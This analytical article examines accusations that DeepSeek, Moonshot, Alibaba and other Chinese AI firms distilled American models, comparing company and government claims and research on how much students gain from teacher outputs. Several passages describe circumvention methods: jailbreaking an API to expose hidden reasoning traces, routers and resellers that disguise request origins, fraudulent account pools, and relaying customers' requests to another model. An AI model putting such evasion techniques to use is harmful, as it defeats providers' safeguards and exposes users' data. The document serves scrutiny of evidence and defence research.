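OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, which complicates its accusation. Ordinary API customers received o1's final answers but not the traces, so DeepSeek couldn't have obtained them just by paying for access. As Interconnects describes the accusation, DeepSeek got the traces by jailbreaking the API, which matches OpenAI's phrase about circumventing guardrails.

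"Reasoning outputs" could mean o1's hidden traces or ordinary worked solutions. If OpenAI meant the hidden traces, DeepSeek's employees had to find a trick that exposed them and repeat it often enough to build a dataset before OpenAI noticed. They also had no full trace to compare the results with, so they couldn't easily tell a real one from an explanation that o1 had made up afterwards. Ordinary worked solutions were easy to get, from GPT-4o as well as from o1, but they are short and tidy. That makes them poor examples for teaching a model to write traces like R1's, which run to thousands of tokens and often double back to correct mistakes.

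OpenAI could clarify this by saying which model the employees used and giving an example of what they obtained. As things stand, the most serious conduct it alleges would also have been the hardest to carry out at scale.

### The memo of February 2026

OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American models and of using their outputs to train R1's successor, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026).

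This time OpenAI described how DeepSeek had got access. It had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its restrictions, including third-party routers that disguise where a request comes from. OpenAI also said it knew that the employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, in a passage that Reuters quoted in The News. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) adds that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of relying on unauthorized resellers. (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington research institute that favours stronger protection against Chinese theft of intellectual property.)

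Code written to collect outputs for distillation is better evidence of intent than heavy traffic. But in its quoted statements, OpenAI doesn't explain how it linked the accounts to employees or learned about the code. Reuters asked DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, for comment and got no immediate reply, according to The News.

The memo also contains little evidence about R1. Its new material concerns what DeepSeek did in 2025, while it was working on other models. If DeepSeek collected outputs that year, it may well have done so in 2024 too, but that is only a reason for suspicion.

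Some people in Washington nonetheless treated the original accusation as settled. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and that DeepSeek itself had described using external data to improve the model. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek does describe gathering problems from outside sources, such as programming competitions, but the only models it names as generating the solutions are its own.

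### The dates in the joint advisory

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, on the US government's behalf, of running an organized campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. Unlike the House committee, they did not hedge, and they named 12 teacher models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) called this level of detail unusually specific.

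The agencies' account is inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled all 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of the 12 didn't exist when DeepSeek released R1. The table lists each teacher's public release date and the earliest DeepSeek model it could have influenced.

| Teacher on the agencies' list | Public release | Earliest DeepSeek model it could have influenced |
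|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Updated R1 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1 in theory, more plausibly V3.2 |
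| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | V3.2 in its final form (December 2025) |

These limits are generous, because a developer needs time to collect outputs, filter them and train on them. Claude 3.7 came out only a month before the updated V3, and GPT-5 only two weeks before V3.1.

The other two names on the list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any model that OpenAI sold. The first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025. So at most three of the 12 teachers could have contributed to the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025.

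The agencies may have been using "R1 and V3" loosely, for the whole series of models up to V3.2. That would make most of the list possible, and the Gemini previews would fit a claim, mentioned by FDD, that the updated R1 drew on Google's models. It wouldn't explain the mid-2025 end date, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't appear until the end of September. I can only guess at how the agencies drafted this, but a campaign that continued until late 2025 would explain the list better than one that stopped mid-year.

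o1 isn't on the list at all. OpenAI's most serious allegation was that DeepSeek extracted reasoning outputs from its models, and o1 was the obvious model to extract them from. The agencies do say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the only OpenAI models they name from before R1 were not reasoning models.

The skills on the agencies' list also match R1's strengths poorly. They include legal work, creative and occupational writing, answering questions and acting as a coach or assistant, but not mathematics, which the agencies do list in their entry on Moonshot. By DeepSeek's figures, mathematics and code made up about 75% of the 800,000 examples on which it fine-tuned R1, and general subjects about 22%. If DeepSeek did use American models for R1 in the way the agencies describe, it most likely used them for the general examples, whose origins it has explained least.

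The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish. Their entry on DeepSeek contains no account records, no amounts and no separate dates for each teacher model, so readers can't tell which parts concern R1 and which concern later models.

### What is established about R1

DeepSeek and its accusers agree that R1's base model was exposed to answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says these answers came from the open web, which would not have required an OpenAI account.

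It is also plausible that DeepSeek employees used OpenAI's models while developing R1. Microsoft's reported observation dates from that period, and OpenAI described particular uses, such as grading, that DeepSeek hasn't specifically denied. But the evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and its largest investor. Sacks and the House committee relied heavily on what companies told them, so their agreement adds little. The joint advisory's dates are too muddled for it to provide independent confirmation.

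Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's reasoning. The replications make that explanation less necessary than it seemed in January 2025, and DeepSeek has denied it in a peer-reviewed setting, where a lie would harm the company if it came out. The two companies' statements may even be compatible. DeepSeek employees could have extracted some reasoning outputs for comparison or for an abandoned experiment, and used OpenAI's models to clean data, while R1 learned to reason from solutions that DeepSeek's own models wrote.

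To settle the matter, an outside auditor would need to look for matches between OpenAI's dated records of what the suspected accounts received and DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for V3 and R1. Neither company has published this material.

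## The collection campaigns reported in 2026

OpenAI has never published a count of what it thinks DeepSeek collected. Other accusers gave numbers in 2026, nearly all of which come from Anthropic. Most are counts of exchanges, where an exchange is one request to a model and its response.

Google published first, on 12 February, the same day as OpenAI's memo to the House committee. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently so that someone could reproduce it in languages other than English. Google says it recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It names no company and attributes such attempts to private firms and researchers worldwide, but Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) later listed Google among the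 companies that accused Chinese firms that month.

Anthropic made three disclosures in 2026. On 23 February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June it sent a letter about Alibaba to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee. Reuters saw the letter, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes it. On 10 September Anthropic published a report covering seven Chinese companies. That month the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory, which names six.

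In the table, "agentic" work means long tasks in which a model plans its own steps and uses tools. Zhipu and Z.AI are the same company.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Abilities or material sought | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning in languages other than English | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Anthropic, February |
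| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Anthropic, February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic's June letter, via AsiaOne |
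| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, agentic tasks, software engineering | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading, new tasks, cyber skills | Anthropic, September |
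| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions, conversations, grading | Anthropic, September |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Other users' exchanges with Claude | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Since at least late 2024 | "Millions" in all | Reasoning, coding, agentic work, specialist subjects | NSA, CISA and FBI |

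Anthropic's totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days come to about 860,000 a day. Moonshot's total is nearly twice as large, but it covers three months and comes to only about 250,000 a day. Anthropic doesn't explain why the periods differ. If it chose DeepSeek's busiest two weeks, the daily figure overstates DeepSeek's usual traffic.

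### Two totals for Alibaba

Anthropic's June count for Alibaba covers 22 April to 5 June, and its September count covers May to July. Adding them would count the five weeks from 1 May to 5 June twice. If Anthropic used the same criteria both times, Alibaba's total from 22 April to the end of July is between about 151 million and 180 million.

On the same assumption, at least 122 million of those exchanges took place after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, up from 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. The increase is plausible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

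Some of it may be due to better detection, though. Anthropic describes two main pools of accounts and says Alibaba moved to the second when Anthropic banned the first. It doesn't say whether the June count covered both pools, or whether Anthropic has since attributed more of the traffic from May to Alibaba.

SCSP's October report still uses an older total of 44.8 million for the Chinese companies' exchanges with Claude. The figure combines the February and June disclosures but leaves out September's.

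### The agencies on Moonshot, MiniMax and others

The NSA, CISA and FBI name many teacher models but give few numbers. They say Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation. StepFun allegedly distilled nine Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic abilities of its Step 4 model. Z.AI had allegedly collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

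Five companies appear in both the advisory and Anthropic's September report. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only in Anthropic's report. The overlap is weaker corroboration than it looks, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies don't say which of their claims rest on companies' information.

Like the entry on DeepSeek, the entries on other companies contain oddities that anyone can check:

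- The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November. Only a later version of M2 could have benefited.
- Moonshot's list of 18 teachers contains both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which is Google's nickname for the same model.
- The same list includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an account or a proxy service.

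The timeline is a more serious problem for the agencies' claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The US Commerce Department restricted Fable on 12 June, and Anthropic then disabled it worldwide, according to AsiaOne. Uren reports that Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would restore access. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had only about two weeks in July, plus whatever time Fable was available before 12 June, to collect Fable's outputs and train on them.

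Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim either. Anthropic, which is best placed to see the traffic, says the campaigns it attributed were aimed at its Opus models and that only one misuse case in the report involved Fable or a Mythos model. That case appears to be Zhipu's attempt to collect Fable's cyber skills, which Zhipu abandoned because of Fable's safeguards. The agencies may have other sources, and Moonshot could have obtained Fable's outputs without Anthropic noticing.

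### From accounts to companies

To accuse a company of distillation, a provider has to show that the same operator runs a group of accounts, that the operator works for the company, and that the company wanted the responses for training.

Anthropic grouped DeepSeek's accounts because they sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic says it used request metadata, such as the network address a request came from, to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers there, and that it matched the metadata in Moonshot's case to the public profiles of senior staff. It also relied on servers and other infrastructure it linked to the companies, and in some cases on industry partners who had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

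Part of the evidence for the campaigns' purpose comes from the prompts. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, look like an attempt to build a dataset, even though a single such request would look innocent.

Anthropic also matched the timing of MiniMax's traffic to the company's public product roadmap, and it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly. The match with the roadmap is better evidence, but others can't check it because Anthropic hasn't published the dates of the traffic.

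A provider can also learn a lot about how a customer uses its responses if the customer builds its training software with the same model. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure. Code in such requests could show what a dataset was for. This may be how Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, though it doesn't explain how it knows.

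The main risk of error comes from the proxy services through which Chinese companies reach Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. These resellers pass on requests and hide where they come from. Their other customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, according to Uren. Anthropic says one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic must therefore sort individual requests, and it gives no estimate of how many it sorts wrongly.

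An employee's ordinary work is also hard to separate from a company's data collection. A programmer at Alibaba who used Claude through a reseller to fix a bug might leave much the same metadata as a colleague building a dataset. Anthropic labels all 151 million exchanges as distillation, although it also describes Alibaba using Claude for AI research.

Outsiders can check very little of this, so readers have to take "high confidence" largely on trust. The same September report also covers a network of deceptive dating apps, and for that case Anthropic published web domains, a network address and app names that other investigators can look up. It published nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Some of this secrecy is justified, because details of how Anthropic recognizes a company would help that company hide.

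### Other people's requests

In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had answered some of their own customers with Claude. It says Moonshot silently forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude, showed customers the responses, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

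DeepSeek was allegedly more selective, looking for people who used its models through separate coding tools, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relaying some of their requests to Claude Opus.

Anthropic says the aim was to collect exchanges for training. The customer gets a better answer, and the company gets requests that would be hard to invent, because they come from people working on real programs with real faults, along with a stronger model's response to each. The customers apparently knew nothing about it. According to Anthropic, their requests exposed passwords for a Russian government database and internal code from several large Chinese companies. One person, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single individual.

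If the allegation is true, some people who thought they were judging Kimi were judging Claude. 林 (2026) points out in a Taiwanese news article, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, that how much this matters depends on the share of requests Moonshot relayed. Anthropic doesn't know that share. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can run those models themselves and compare the results with the companies' online services. The comparison is imperfect, because a model trained on Claude's responses may sound like Claude.

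Relaying was probably a minor source of Moonshot's data. If the ten-day period was typical, Moonshot relayed about 30,000 requests a day, which would account for roughly an eighth of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it between May and July.

China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, says Alibaba's larger campaign isn't the focus. The investigation doesn't establish that either company sent such data, but the regulator could demand records that Anthropic has never seen, and it has no obvious reason to favour an American company.

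Xiaomi allegedly saved conversations between customers and its MiMo models, later replayed them to Claude, and used the results for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's responses to customers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to gather conversations for this purpose, because most of the replaying began as the trial was ending. But free trials are common, and Xiaomi could have decided how to use the conversations after collecting them.

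A company can also train on Claude's outputs without sending Claude any requests. Uren reports that Chinese customers pay resellers as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude. Resellers can charge so little partly because they sell logs of their customers' requests and responses to Chinese developers. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such logs from data vendors.

MiniMax allegedly went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. Anthropic infers the motive from the service offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's. This isn't very strong evidence, since a Chinese customer can buy MiniMax's models directly and would go to a reseller for American ones. A hidden reseller could exist simply to make money and still produce useful logs.

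### What the accused companies have said

The accused companies have said almost nothing in response. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters about the February accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and it hadn't answered Global Times by the time Chen and Zhang published their article. 林 reports that in September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry sent outside office hours. Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax do not appear to have replied publicly to the September report.

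In the July statement that CSET translated, China's Ministry of Commerce defended the companies, arguing that the accusations lack evidence and ignore the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. The short interval is a fair objection to the claim about Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It is a weaker objection to claims of distillation in general, because a company can collect outputs from older models for months and switch to a new one within a day, as MiniMax allegedly did. When the ministry rejected the joint advisory in September, it threatened to retaliate against any measures that used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

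### Evidence from Chinese documents

Reuters took a different approach and read what Chinese developers had written about their own work. It reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) gives three examples:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
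- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.
- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organize such work.

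The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers were training systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

These documents don't depend on an American company's records, and the researchers had no reason to invent a practice that could embarrass them. The Alibaba paper in particular is hard to reconcile with the ministry's denial that Chinese companies distil American models. But the three examples are small, openly described projects, mostly using teachers that were no longer at the frontier. They don't confirm the fraudulent accounts, the relayed customers or the millions of exchanges.

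Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, without telling companies to distil American models. The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The documents show that the government knows about the technique and promotes it, but not that it knew about particular campaigns. An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several.

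### What a count of exchanges can show

Heavy, sustained traffic is good evidence that a company wanted a model's outputs. Alibaba allegedly kept collecting outputs after Anthropic banned thousands of its accounts, which takes some organization. The traffic is weaker evidence of how valuable the outputs were, because resellers' discounts make large volumes much cheaper than they would be at Anthropic's official prices.

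Request volume alone isn't enough to identify distillation. The dating-app network in Anthropic's September report used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day. Zhipu's alleged distillation campaign averaged about 200,000 a day. Anthropic could tell the two apart only by the content of the requests.

Nor is an exchange the same thing as a training example. A model that fixes a program may need dozens of requests to finish one task. If Alibaba's tasks took 50 requests each on average, 151 million exchanges would amount to about 3 million tasks, before Alibaba discarded failures and duplicates. (How many tokens this represents is a separate calculation, which affects estimates of the compute saved.)

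Many exchanges don't produce new material. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June to Zhipu and says Zhipu used most of them to clean text it had already distilled. Cleaning can improve a dataset, but the number of exchanges then overstates how many new solutions Zhipu obtained.

The counts can also be too low. When SenseTime buys a log from a reseller, Anthropic has recorded the request as somebody else's. And a small collection may matter more than a large one. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February were less than 1% of that month's total, but they included grading for reinforcement learning, where one model's judgements can influence much of another's training.

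To measure how the exchanges affected a finished model, a researcher would need to know which of them were used to train it, then train the same model without them and compare the two. Only the accused companies have the data to do this. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of Qwen, but does not estimate how much this improved the models.

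## How much ability a student model gains

Outside researchers can't run that comparison on Qwen or Kimi, but they can run it on student models they train themselves. They test an open-weight model, fine-tune it on a teacher's outputs and test it again. The results range from large gains to losses, depending on what the student trained on and how good it was beforehand.

### From copying style to copying reasoning

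The best-known early experiment made imitation look like a poor way to catch up. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text from ChatGPT, much of it from conversations users had shared online. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' responses as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, and training on more of its text hardly helped. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, which raters mistook for ability.

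Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation did work on a narrow task. A student trained on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question got better at that kind of question. Larger students also did better than smaller ones, so the researchers advised open-source developers to build stronger pretrained models instead of copying ChatGPT more widely.

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 paper reported a much better result. DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without any reinforcement learning. It also trained one of the same pretrained models, Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to test whether a model of that size could learn as much from its own attempts.

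The distilled version scored higher on every test. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it scored 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scored 57.2%, compared with 40.2%. The difference was smaller on graduate-level science questions (62.1% and 55.0%) and smallest on MATH-500, a set of competition problems on which both versions scored above 90% (94.3% and 91.6%). The distilled version came fairly close on AIME to R1 itself, which scored 79.8% and is about 20 times as large.

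Several things had changed since 2023, and nobody has tested their effects separately. In 2023 ChatGPT gave finished answers, which could show a student model what a good answer looks like but seldom how to reach one. R1's examples include the reasoning, with its mistakes and corrections. DeepSeek also discarded solutions with wrong final answers, while the shared ChatGPT conversations used earlier had no such check. The student models were also better to begin with. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens, while the LLaMA models that Gudibande and colleagues used were pretrained on about 1 trillion.

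The tests differed too. A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, and a modest set of conversations can't add much to it. Competition mathematics benefits from long, careful working, which a student can learn from far fewer examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 8 of the 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics new to the student, so they more likely taught it to reason at greater length with what it already knew.

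### Traces, summaries and answers

If seeing the teacher's working matters so much, a student that sees only final answers should gain much less. Allouah and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their paper. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Meta, on the outputs of current commercial models from three frontier companies, then measured its performance on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

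| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The student learned less from summaries than from traces, but it still gained a useful amount, generally more than from answers alone. All three providers normally hide or summarize their models' full reasoning, so the "traces" were presumably the step-by-step working the models wrote out for the user.

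The scores in the first row understate the ability Llama already had. Meta reports that its own post-trained version of the same model scored 77.7% on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt, so the pretrained model must already have contained much of what it needed for school arithmetic. Without further training, such a model may stray from the question or fail to give its answer in the form the scoring program requires.

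Learning the format, in the narrow sense of stating an answer, explains only a little of the gain on GSM8K. The student trained on questions and answers had learned to do this and still got over 96% of the problems wrong. It had also learned to answer without working through the problem, and a small model that does so mostly guesses. The jump to more than 50% came from learning to write out the steps. That makes the model more useful, but it may not have required a frontier teacher, because the worked solutions by people that come with GSM8K might have taught the same habit.

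On MATH, format probably explains more of the gain. Training on answers alone brought the student to 11.25%. Gemini's traces added less than a percentage point, and Claude's, which helped most, added about five.

The main experiment in the same paper used an open-weight teacher of seven billion parameters, itself one of R1's distilled students. After training on its traces, Llama reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, roughly what it achieved with the commercial teachers. Either the student was too small to benefit from a better teacher, or the problems were too easy for one to make a difference. In both cases, the experiment provides little evidence about what a follower gains from Claude or GPT that it couldn't get from a free model.

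For some tasks, a student can learn the skill from the teacher's final answers alone. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student to turn news articles into a short summary and a set of labels. The teacher was an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the student saw only its final outputs for 401 articles. On 93 other articles, a panel of three AI judges found that training had closed 58% of the gap in summary quality between the untrained student and the teacher. The trained student took 0.8 seconds per article, compared with 39 seconds for the teacher.

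Chaganti also tried a teacher of the same size that wasn't a reasoning model, and its students summarized no better than the untrained student. The reasoning teacher evidently wrote more instructive summaries, and the student could learn from them without seeing the reasoning. A summary shows most of what there is to learn about summarizing, but the answer "999,000" doesn't show how to multiply, so hiding reasoning traces protects mathematical ability from copying better than it protects writing ability.

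All these experiments tested the student right after fine-tuning. A serious follower would continue with reinforcement learning, and there the evidence conflicts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, argues that protecting exact traces is important for cyber safety. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work and then gave them light reinforcement learning. Students that had learned from exact traces outperformed those that had learned from high-level summaries, but O'Shei doesn't say by how much.

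Two months earlier, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had reported nearly the opposite in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. After reinforcement learning, students that started from data easily obtained through current APIs had improved as much as students that started from full hidden traces.

The two results may be compatible. Approximate traces may be enough to give reinforcement learning its early successes, after which the quality of the start matters less. OpenAI's student models had only a little reinforcement learning, so their starting advantage may not have had time to fade. The tasks may also matter, since the missing steps in a long piece of security work are probably harder to guess than those in a mathematics problem. OpenAI also sells the models whose traces it wants to protect. Javaheri and colleagues' set-up is more realistic for a company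 such as Moonshot or Alibaba, and if they are right, most published comparisons overstate the value of exact traces.

### New knowledge and more reliable use of old knowledge

A higher score can mean that a student solves problems it could never solve before, or that it more often solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, call these capability and accuracy. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model solves question $i$ in one attempt. Accuracy over $N$ questions is the average of $p_i$, and capability with $k$ attempts per question is

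$$\text{Cap}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a model solves one question half the time and another 2% of the time. Its accuracy is 26%. With 256 attempts at each question it will almost certainly solve both, so its capability is over 99%. If training changes the two probabilities to 95% and zero, accuracy rises to 47.5% while capability falls to 50%.

Kim and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made two small Qwen models better at questions they already solved fairly often, but sometimes made them stop solving questions they had rarely solved. This is because training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a question fails, and the updates that help with easier questions can make correct answers to harder ones even rarer.

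A teacher could in principle help by supplying solutions that the student never finds. To see when this happens, Kim and colleagues compared an undistilled model with two distilled ones. DeepSeek had trained one on R1's 800,000 examples. Kim and colleagues trained the other on a teacher's solutions, but only to questions that the model could already solve in some of its attempts. Both distilled models were much more accurate, but only DeepSeek's could solve meaningfully more questions. The other model got worse on the hardest questions, just as had happened with reinforcement learning.

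Kim and colleagues conclude that learning a teacher's reasoning patterns makes a student more reliable, but only new knowledge lets it solve problems it couldn't before. The comparison isn't clean, because DeepSeek's model also trained on far more examples, and the extra practice may have contributed. The distinction is still useful for judging a follower. If the follower's pretrained model already contains the relevant knowledge, distillation mainly makes it more reliable, which reinforcement learning could also do. If the teacher has learned something missing from the follower's data, such as methods for research-level physics, training on its outputs may let the follower solve problems that more attempts would not. This fits Lambert's view that the benefits are very uneven across subjects.

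### Small students, strong teachers

The best available model may not be the best teacher for a small student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reported that small students often learned more from smaller teachers, or from teachers that wrote shorter traces. Researchers call this the capacity gap, meaning that the student can't make use of the teacher's solutions even though they are correct.

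*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated those experiments and also compared each student's score with its score before distillation, which the earlier work had not done. The students were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that their developer had already post-trained. One pair of teachers differed in size (3 and 72 billion parameters) and another in the length of their traces. Most of the students scored lower on five mathematics tests after distillation than before, which suggests that the earlier experiments had largely been comparing how much distillation lowered students' scores.

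It is unclear why the students got worse. The training questions came from the standard MATH set, and the students had probably already learned most of what they could from it. Fine-tuning may then have replaced better habits with the teacher's, which would fit the finding that students whose parameters changed less also lost less ability. However, fine-tuning doesn't always harm such students. Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved one of the same models with 1,000 carefully chosen questions.

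Kajitsuka and colleagues then picked 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers beat students by more than 30 points on average, and used only students smaller than their teachers. Distillation from teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters consistently helped on 11 of the tasks. Eight of those 11 showed some sign of a capacity gap, with the smallest students doing better under the smaller teacher. When the teachers differed in the length of their traces, only two of ten tasks showed a gap. Where one teacher was much better at the task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. These results come mostly from single training runs with small tests, so the task counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

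In a further analysis in the same paper, much of the stronger teacher's advantage disappeared when the researchers trained only on questions that both teachers had answered correctly. This suggests that the stronger teacher helped mainly by solving more questions, including harder ones, and so supplying more examples. Its explanations were not much more instructive. For a follower, a frontier teacher would therefore be most valuable on problems that cheaper models can't solve at all.

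Larger students also seem able to use more of what a teacher writes. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave students the first quarter, half or three-quarters of each of 1,000 correct solutions and let them finish. A student with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71% of the time, one with 1.7 billion 85%, and one with 4 billion 92%. Most of the improvement came on solutions that were hard for the smallest student to continue.

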